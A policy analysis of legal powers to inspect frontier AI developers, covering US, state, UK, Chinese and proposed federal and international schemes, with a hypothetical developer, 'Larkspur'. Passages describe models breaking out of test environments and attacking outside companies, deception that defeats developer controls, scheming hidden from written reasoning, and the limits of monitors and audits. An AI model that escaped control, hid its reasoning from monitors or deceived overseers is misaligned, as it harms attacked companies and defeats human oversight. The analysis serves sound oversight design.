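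While the reporting requirement was in force, critics questioned whether the Defense Production Act could support continuing reports from an industry in peacetime. The government had mostly used section 705 of the Act for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. LawAI considered the legal objections weak but the use unusual. Congress had also set the Act to expire in September 2025, so an inspectorate built on it would depend on Congress to keep renewing it.

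LawAI also lists the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, among the more promising authorities. If Larkspur publicly promised to run break-in tests only on disconnected machines and then broke the promise, the Commission could investigate it for deceiving customers and demand documents and testimony. A company that promised less would be safer from such a case. The government could also attach conditions to federal money, much as it does for animal laboratories, by writing a right of inspection into its contracts with developers. A developer that did not want the money could refuse.

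LawAI concludes that existing statutes cannot support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. Licensed private verifiers, which the FRONTIER Act would introduce, would require a new law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

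Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it defeats the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody might well fall outside both categories, so the law would probably not have required the disclosures that developers made in summer 2026.

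California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no right to enter a laboratory, test a model or question staff, although the law protects some employees who report dangers. The Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and has a general power to subpoena documents and witnesses. The subpoena power is the state's best means of checking a developer's account, but somebody must suspect a violation before it can be used, and the summaries are unlikely to raise suspicion if the developer writes them carefully.

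New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess the largest developers and publish yearly reports. The office could matter more than the fines, because the department already has staff who supervise banks and insurers. But the Act does not give the office the power bank examiners have to enter a company's premises and inspect its records.

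### Britain's reliance on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, enter an office or fine anyone. It tests models before release only with the developer's agreement.

Britain's arrangement, which relies on developers' consent, has nevertheless worked better than the EU's at times. In spring 2026 European officials had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the British institute had already tested it. The comparison suggests that developers give access to testers they find competent or useful. It does not show that voluntary access works better than compelled access, because the Commission's enforcement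 powers had not yet taken effect.

Consent is less reliable when the tester and the developer have different interests. A company may welcome a free test of its model but be unwilling to hand over its security logs after something has gone wrong. The institute could publicise the refusal, or the government could threaten to legislate, but neither would get the institute the logs.

Britain's data protection regulator can inspect AI companies, but only to check how they handle personal information. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can require access to premises, records and staff, and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It could investigate whether Larkspur trained a model on people's medical records, but not a break-in test that used no personal data.

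### China's inspections of public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to cooperate when authorities inspect their services. Under Article 19, a company must explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. It must also give the inspectors technical help. The inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. If a company breaks the rules, officials can order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Fines come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

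Chinese officials also test models before the public can use them. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China was testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. Britain and the United States have no compulsory government test like this. But censorship is one of the test's main purposes, and a model's answers on politics don't show whether it is good at breaking into computers.

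The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a model for internal use. Separate cybersecurity rules issued in 2018 allow police to enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies, question those responsible for security and copy records. These rules cover network security in general and were not written for AI experiments, but they could let police look into a Chinese Larkspur's connected test machine.

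### When an American inspector would need a warrant

If Congress created an AI inspectorate, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, would limit how its officers could enter facilities. The leading case began in 1975, when a workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. When the owner learned that nobody had complained and that the business had come up in the agency's selection process, he refused to let the inspector into the working area without a warrant.

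In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant if the business owner objected, but it made the warrant easy to get. The agency did not have to show that a violation was likely. It could instead show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry. A judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

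Congress could authorize yearly inspections of every AI developer above a certain size, plus extra random ones, and inspectors could get warrants for them without suspecting a violation. A warrant only enforces a power that a statute has already created, though. Workplace safety inspectors can get a warrant today to check Larkspur's offices for hazards to its workers, but no federal statute lets anyone enter routinely to read the logs of its break-in tests.

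In some industries the government can inspect businesses without a warrant. Police in Brooklyn inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard, where he dismantled cars, and found stolen vehicles. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the search because vehicle dismantling was a closely regulated business whose owners could expect inspections. For such a search to be legal, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

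In *Lesser v. Espy* (1994), a federal appeals court applied the *Burger* exception to a business that bred rabbits for laboratories and allowed warrantless inspections under the Animal Welfare Act. If Congress sought the same treatment for frontier AI, it could cite a substantial interest in preventing attacks on outsiders' computers, but it would find it harder to show that requiring warrants would defeat the purpose of the inspections. An inspector can obtain a warrant without telling the developer and still arrive unannounced, and logs that the developer has to preserve will still exist after a judge has reviewed the application.

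*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes the exception for closely regulated industries a poor basis for a new inspectorate. A city ordinance required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an operator who refused could be jailed. The Supreme Court struck it down because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It noted that in 45 years it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Each carried a clear and significant risk to public welfare. The ordinary licences and health rules that apply to hotels were not enough to qualify them.

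Frontier AI might meet the risk requirement, at least since the summer of 2026, but it would probably fail the regulation requirement because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish and report information. A detailed federal licensing system would strengthen the argument, but Congress would be unwise to rely on it when *Barlow's* offers a safer route.

*Patel* also affects demands for records, which would be most of an AI inspector's work. If an inspector asked for Larkspur's April logs, no one could punish Larkspur for refusing until it had a chance to contest the demand before a judge or another neutral official. That delay would give a dishonest company time to delete files. The Court addressed this risk for hotels by saying that officers who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. For a developer, the equivalent would be an order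 to preserve the logs, perhaps with someone else holding a copy until the dispute is decided.

Developers can also waive the objection by consenting to inspections, for example in a government contract. If an inspector needs new consent for each visit, however, the developer can refuse access, as it can with Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The powers compared

The table shows each authority's powers as of 5 December 2026, excluding ordinary criminal searches. "By consent" means the developer can refuse.

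| Authority | Demand documents | Test the model | Enter premises | Question staff | Stop work | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, including weights | No | No | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Office, for products built on a developer's own model | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw the product | Yes, plus daily penalties |
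| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, under export law | Yes, about exports | No | No routine right | By subpoena, about exports | Can block exports, including some access by foreign citizens | Yes |
| California, under SB 53 | Reports and summaries; more by subpoena | No | No | By subpoena | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
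| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Reports; more by subpoena | No | No | By subpoena | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent | No | No |
| Chinese authorities, for public AI services | Yes | Yes | Yes, by police under cybersecurity rules | Yes | Can suspend the service | Yes, under other laws |

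## What powers would the proposed oversight bodies have?

Under the most detailed American proposal, developers would hire government-licensed private firms and give them access to frontier laboratories. A rival plan would send in federal inspectors who could shut down an AI system. Sam Altman and others have instead suggested an international agency, which could in principle inspect data centres in both the United States and China.

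The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, centers on private verification by licensed firms, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

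Trahan outlined substantial revisions on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text is still the only complete version of the bill. Any bill still pending when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 dies, so the sponsors may have to start again. They would do so under new Democratic majorities in both chambers, won in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

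### Who would need a verifier

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Only a "very large" frontier developer would need an IVO. A developer is very large if it and its affiliates, in total over the previous 36 months, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

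If Larkspur has taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion, it needs an IVO. If it had spent only $9 billion, it would be a "large" developer, with lighter duties. It would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and hire an auditor each year, licensed or not, to check that it was following the framework.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system, could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods allowed a company to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring that company under the Act.

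An independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether a developer had reduced "catastrophic risk" to an acceptable level. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

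The Home Office similarly weighs harm against benefit before it licenses an animal experiment, but an IVO would count only harm to people and property, so it would have no reason to ask whether Larkspur's shutdown tests distressed the model. The test is also loose. A developer that expects its model to cure cancer could claim benefits large enough to justify almost any risk, and the bill does not tell an IVO how to check such a claim.

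### Getting and losing a licence

A firm that wants to be an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would update them, how it would check that developers had corrected faults, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license the firm only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks, such as biological weapons.

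The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, it seriously departed from the plan, it lost its independence, or new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses, though it may also tempt them to add unnecessary recommendations to protect themselves.

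The main penalty an IVO would face is losing its licence, because the bill makes it largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. The one exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and the plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be found guilty of wilful misconduct. If a verified model wiped a company's servers and caused $2 billion in losses, the company could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied about the model. The bill prohibits such lies but sets no fine for them, although the general federal law against false statements to the government would apply.

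Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms would enter the business, since a single disaster could produce claims far larger than a specialist testing company could pay or insure against. But fear of lawsuits also helps keep auditors careful, and the bill removes nearly all of it. A cap on damages would have limited the firms' risk while leaving them more reason to be careful.

### What a verifier could see

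Larkspur would have to give its IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. To investigate the test machine that was online for six hours in May, the IVO could ask for the network logs, interview the engineer and examine the machine. Larkspur could impose reasonable security measures narrowly tailored to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, such as having the IVO read the logs on site. The IVO would have to describe any material restriction in its report, so officials would at least learn if April's logs were missing.

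The IVO's work would also cover catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. It could therefore examine a model like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in without having to establish that the developer had put it on the market.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes access "at any time", but the bill's access clause omits those words and gives the IVO no right to arrive unannounced. The IVO has to request access, so Larkspur will know what it has asked for. By contrast, an animal research inspector who arrives without warning sees the cages as they are that morning.

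Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill starts oversight too late because it lacks contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. The objection about records is well founded. Larkspur and its IVO would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but the bill does not expressly require Larkspur to log its tests. If the company routinely deleted network logs after 30 days, an IVO that arrived in August could do little about a lapse in May. The Under Secretary could close this gap by adding record-keeping to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

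### From report to publication

An IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to report at least every six months. The system would take much longer than that to start, because developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first licence was issued, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing it. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 August, to write the licensing rules. Even if the first IVO received its licence that same day, which is optimistic, Larkspur would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one.

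Suppose Larkspur's IVO then delivered its first report on 1 February 2029. The deadlines would be as follows.

| Date | Day | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2029 | 0 | The IVO sends its report to Larkspur and the Under Secretary simultaneously |
| 15 February | 14 | Larkspur tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 22 February | 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
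| 3 March | 30 | Larkspur sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |
| 1 August | 181 | The IVO's next report is due, if it has not reported sooner |

The public would see the first findings about two years after the bill became law. The government would receive them in full a month earlier, at the same time as Larkspur. This is an improvement on a private contract under which a developer can bargain over what an assessor passes on.

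The process is weakest at day 14, when Larkspur must describe its response to the recommendations but is not expressly required to follow them. If Larkspur truthfully replied on time that it had rejected every one, the IVO would record its disapproval a week later, and Larkspur would probably owe no fine for ignoring the advice. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", but its list of finable violations does not mention those rules. Prosecutors would have a better case if Larkspur had broken its own published framework, because the bill legally requires it to follow that framework.

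If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had gained a new ability, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report, rather than having to wait six months. Larkspur would have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to judge the response. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or to check whether another assessor could reproduce the findings. The wording does not require the same IVO to carry it out, so the government could use a second firm to check the first.

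The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. The bill does not define loss of control, but it would be hard to exclude a case in which a model escaped its test environment and attacked a real company.

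Larkspur would make its own redactions to the public report. It could remove information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and it would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports, could ask the Under Secretary for a review if they thought Larkspur had removed too much. The Under Secretary could read the original in private and would have 30 days to decide. Journalists, and companies that a model had attacked, could not start a review. They could not get the original through a freedom of information request either, because the bill exempts these reports.

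### Thirty days of refused access

If Larkspur refused to let the IVO see the April logs, it could be fined up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a separate violation. Thirty days of refusal could therefore lead to fines of up to $30 million, or 0.6 per cent of the $5 billion in three-year revenue that makes a developer very large. A company just over that threshold takes in about $139 million in an average month, so the maximum fine would be a serious penalty, equal to roughly a fifth of its revenue during the refusal.

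A $30 million fine would matter much less to a bigger company. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much in a little over five hours. The EU's ceiling of 3 per cent of turnover would allow a fine of $1.5 billion for that developer, which would have to refuse continuously for more than four years before the American fine reached the same amount. Prosecutors could argue that each document Larkspur withheld was a separate violation, which would multiply the total. They could also ask a court to order access, and for a rich company that order would probably matter more than the fine.

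The IVO could not impose the fine or obtain the court order itself, but it could refer a violation to the federal Attorney General and to participating state attorneys general, who could sue. A state would have to defer to any federal case over the same violations. The bill does not require anyone to act on a referral, so an administration friendly to Larkspur could decline to act, although a state could still sue.

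Developers might challenge the access rule in court. In *Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Supreme Court required a chance for neutral review before the city could punish a hotel for withholding records. The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for contesting an IVO's request before the daily penalty starts to accumulate. A judge would decide whether a developer owed anything, which may satisfy *Patel*, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by letting developers seek a quick ruling while they preserve the records.

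### Emergency orders

An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO. Such an order could stop an experiment while it was running, which American animal inspectors cannot do.

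If Larkspur's IVO reached that conclusion on 1 June 2029, it would have to alert the Secretary by 4 June. Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give Larkspur notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. If the Secretary served the order on 5 June, Larkspur would have until 15 June to request a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

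The provisional order would lapse by 20 July unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Larkspur could not avoid the order by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

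No court could review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Larkspur could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days and, if the Secretary let the order lapse, might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was lawful. The public might not know about the order, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

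Larkspur could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days and expedite the case, but filing suit would not suspend the order. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, courts usually defer to officials on technical questions. Larkspur would have 30 days to appeal a final judgment to the D.C. Circuit. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

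The best argument for limiting the courts is speed, since a model could help someone release a pathogen before the parties had finished filing briefs. The argument against is that the Secretary is a political appointee who answers to the president and does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Six weeks without a leading model could also badly damage a company that had displeased the White House.

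The bill would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Under the bill, Anthropic could have challenged that action in court if it rested substantially on such a risk. Officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

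### What changed after June

Obernolte and Trahan had released an earlier version on 4 June in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which they then split into 11 bills. The draft required an IVO for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and had no spending test. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed an IVO under the draft but does not under the July bill.

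The sponsors strengthened the bill in other places. They cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. The draft let developers impose "access limitations" on IVOs, and the July bill drops those words. The July bill also has IVOs report to the government and the developer at the same time, and it protects an IVO's licence if the developer ignored its sound advice. The emergency orders appear to be new, since the draft's table of contents lists no such section.

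But the FRONTIER Act drops the protection for whistleblowers that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's main requirements. This is a serious gap in a system that relies on requests, because an IVO cannot ask for a record it does not know exists. An engineer who knew that a test machine had been online could tell the IVO where to look, but would risk her job. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years to run the system, whereas the July bill provides only for registration fees.

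Both versions would block some state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The July bill would block state laws on a narrower set of subjects (risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting), but it drops the draft's three-year time limit. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the bill's targets. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. The July bill would override such laws immediately, although its own IVO assessments are unlikely to begin before then.

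Trahan's November outline addresses several of these criticisms. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that stronger state laws would survive, there would be more verification, and federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The last change would fix the weakness on day 14. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the private-verifier model, had asked for something similar in July so that the government could act before a catastrophe was imminent.

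### A public regulator with its own inspectors

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, has proposed putting the federal government in charge of inspection. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and to operate under round-the-clock federal oversight, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). In late November, the Act was still an outline and had not been introduced as a bill.

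Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, that would oversee compliance and approve companies worth less than $1 billion. Congress would have to approve larger ones. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reported to its board. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* adds that the worst offenders could lose their charters.

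The advantage of a charter is that the people who found a danger could also stop it. At Envigo, those two jobs belonged to different agencies. A charter inspector who found Larkspur's model attacking outside computers could shut it down that afternoon, without writing to the Secretary of Commerce. Larkspur would have no say in who inspected it and could not hire a more lenient inspector the following year. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, points out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business.

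Jayapal's plan would have Congress vote on the charters of AI companies worth more than $1 billion, which include every leading developer. Congress is poorly suited to this work because it moves slowly and members could trade their votes for a data centre in their district. The 11 bills of Obernolte's AI package that cleared a House committee in July, for example, had not reached the floor by mid-September. A better-designed regulator could avoid these problems. The plan also does not define an "AI company", so it might cover a five-person firm that adapts somebody else's model. It combines safety inspection with union rights, board seats and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, each of which would bring it new opponents.

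A more general objection is that any regulator would be too slow. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, so rules that Congress or an agency sets today will soon be wrong. Competing verifiers could improve their tests without waiting for a new regulation, and the government could withdraw the licences of those that fell behind. This is the best argument for private verification, and it is strong when someone has to work out how to test a model for a newly discovered ability.

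The argument is weaker against public inspectors. An inspector does not need a new regulation to discover that Larkspur broke its own promise to keep test machines offline. The FRONTIER Act would also be slow, since it requires government rules before any IVO can start work and would probably produce no public assessment for two years. An existing agency with a right of entry could visit much sooner, if it had the staff.

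Critics of private verifiers worry more that they would be lenient. Larkspur would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, as a company does with its financial auditor. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to make the fee for its annual compliance audit depend on the result, but leaves the corresponding rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. The bill itself doesn't stop Larkspur from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one when the contract ends. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need an IVO, so losing one client could ruin a firm. The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be honest, but it could lose a client next month and might lose its licence only years later, after a model had failed.

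Public inspectors can be lenient too. The laboratories that APHIS regulates do not pay its staff, yet the agency discounted its fines heavily and dropped serious cases. A charter authority could also hesitate to use its most severe power, because withdrawing Larkspur's charter would cut off its customers and put thousands of people out of work. The NIH presumably faces a similar hesitation before it withdraws approval from a whole university.

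The two designs have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Private firms could do the six-monthly assessments, while a small public inspectorate made unannounced visits, rechecked some of the firms' work and ordered corrections. The November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would grant the power to order corrections, but Trahan's outline, as reported, does not include federal inspectors with a right of entry.

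### An agency that inspects data centres

Neither an IVO nor a charter inspector could enter a laboratory in Beijing. A government that fears a foreign rival will be reluctant to slow its own developers unless it can check that the rival is slowing down too. This is the main argument for an international inspectorate. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed a threshold of capability or computing power.

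The IAEA mainly checks the accounts that governments keep of their nuclear material. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, put seals on containers and install cameras to make sure none has gone missing. If a country cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Like an IVO, the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

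Inspectors would track advanced chips much as nuclear inspectors track plutonium. Governments would declare their large data centres and the chips in each one. Inspectors would count the chips, compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records, and look for training runs larger than the treaty allowed. A large data centre is difficult to hide because it uses a huge amount of electricity and needs equipment that only a few companies supply.

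Counting chips shows only what a country could do with them, because the same chips can train a new model one week and run a model that answers customers' questions the next. To find out what the chips had computed, inspectors would need records they could trust, and governments would suspect the inspectors of spying. A finished model is also harder to contain than plutonium, because somebody could copy its weights to another building before the inspectors arrived.

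Another drawback of the nuclear precedent is that its treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the other three recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily, at sites they choose to offer. A treaty on those terms would exempt the United States and China, which have the leading AI laboratories, from mandatory inspection. To cover them, an AI treaty would have to demand more of both countries than the nuclear treaty does.

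Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have also missed violations and lost access. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were regularly visiting its declared sites. Governments then negotiated an additional agreement that lets the agency visit undeclared sites at short notice, but countries can decline to sign it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The expulsion still served as a public warning, and an AI treaty could provide a similar warning if a government suddenly closed its data centres to inspectors.

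An international agency would have been of little use against the break-ins of summer 2026, because they happened during security tests, which need far less computing power than training a frontier model. An inspector counting chips to detect a secret training run could have overlooked Larkspur's test machine even while it was online.

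## What can outside assessors see and publish when a company invites them in?

While Congress debates who should inspect AI laboratories, a few outsiders already work inside them by invitation. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have laptops and desks at Anthropic and can publish their conclusions without the company's approval. OpenAI has let in four organisations on narrower terms. Both companies can remove information from the published reports, and no law requires either to keep the assessors.

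### From public documents to a desk inside

Each level of access lets assessors see something that the lower levels don't. At the lowest level, they see a company's public documents, such as its safety policy and the system card, a report on testing that it publishes with a new model. These documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Most outside assessments use only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues.

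At the next level of access, the assessor sends questions to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have mostly tested frontier models this way, before release. She learns more if she can also query a "helpful-only" version, but she can't find out by querying a model whether Larkspur kept its test machines offline.

The next kind of access is to the raw reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In METR research that Charnock and colleagues cite, access to this reasoning raised the average rate at which monitors caught bad behaviour from 52 to 80 per cent.

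A still higher level of access covers the model's weights, its internal activity and its checkpoints, which are copies the developer saves during training. Checkpoints can show behaviour that is no longer visible in the finished model. During one phase of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be under test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear as the model learns to leave them out of its written reasoning.

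None of this shows how the company behaves. To learn that, an assessor needs internal documents and access to staff. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about how they use and monitor their own models. Interviews add context that documents lack. For example, Larkspur's logs would show that a machine was online in May, but only the engineer could explain whether anyone had thought it mattered.

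The highest level of access is an embedded assessment, in which the assessor works inside the company. The assessor can work on live systems, sit in on meetings and compare the written procedures with what staff actually do. Charnock and colleagues date the first one to March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic. Embedding can also be safer for the developer than remote access, because sensitive material stays on company machines. But employees may talk less freely around an outsider, or move the conversation to a channel the assessor can't see.

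The levels of access are only roughly ordered. An assessor may have a model's weights without ever meeting an engineer, or work in the company's offices without permission to look at the weights.

### What the four assurance levels can detect

A company could announce an "independent audit" after granting any of this access, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

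AAL-1 was the best anyone was doing in January 2026. At that level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company gives her, and her conclusions are mainly about a particular system. At Larkspur, she could find that the model is dangerous or that the records in her sample contradict the safety policy, but she could not discover a log that the company had left out.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole. She might notice that Larkspur's security and testing teams describe the same machine differently, or find a powerful internal model that no system card mentions, but she could still miss a careful deception.

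AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors would make still fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures. An AAL-3 audit would probably expose most honest mistakes and some lies, but only AAL-4 would rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

METR's current access to Anthropic looks close to AAL-2. OpenAI's assessors see some material as sensitive as what METR sees, but each examines only part of the company.

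Findings at any level can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true.

### How much access is enough?

Assessors want more access to models than companies want to give them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps. They used small neural networks, called probes, as stand-ins for auditors. They varied how deep into the audited model a probe had access (*ℓ*), how many queries it could make (*n*) and the probe's size (*p*), which was their measure of compute. For each combination, they recorded *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*), the best score that any of their probe designs achieved. If two combinations gave the same score, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

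In the fairness task, the probes estimated the gap between a model's average outputs for two groups. If a model approves loans for 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Across 1,650 small models that the researchers trained for the purpose, extra queries and bigger probes improved the estimates more than deeper access did. That makes sense, because assessors can estimate average outputs without seeing inside the model.

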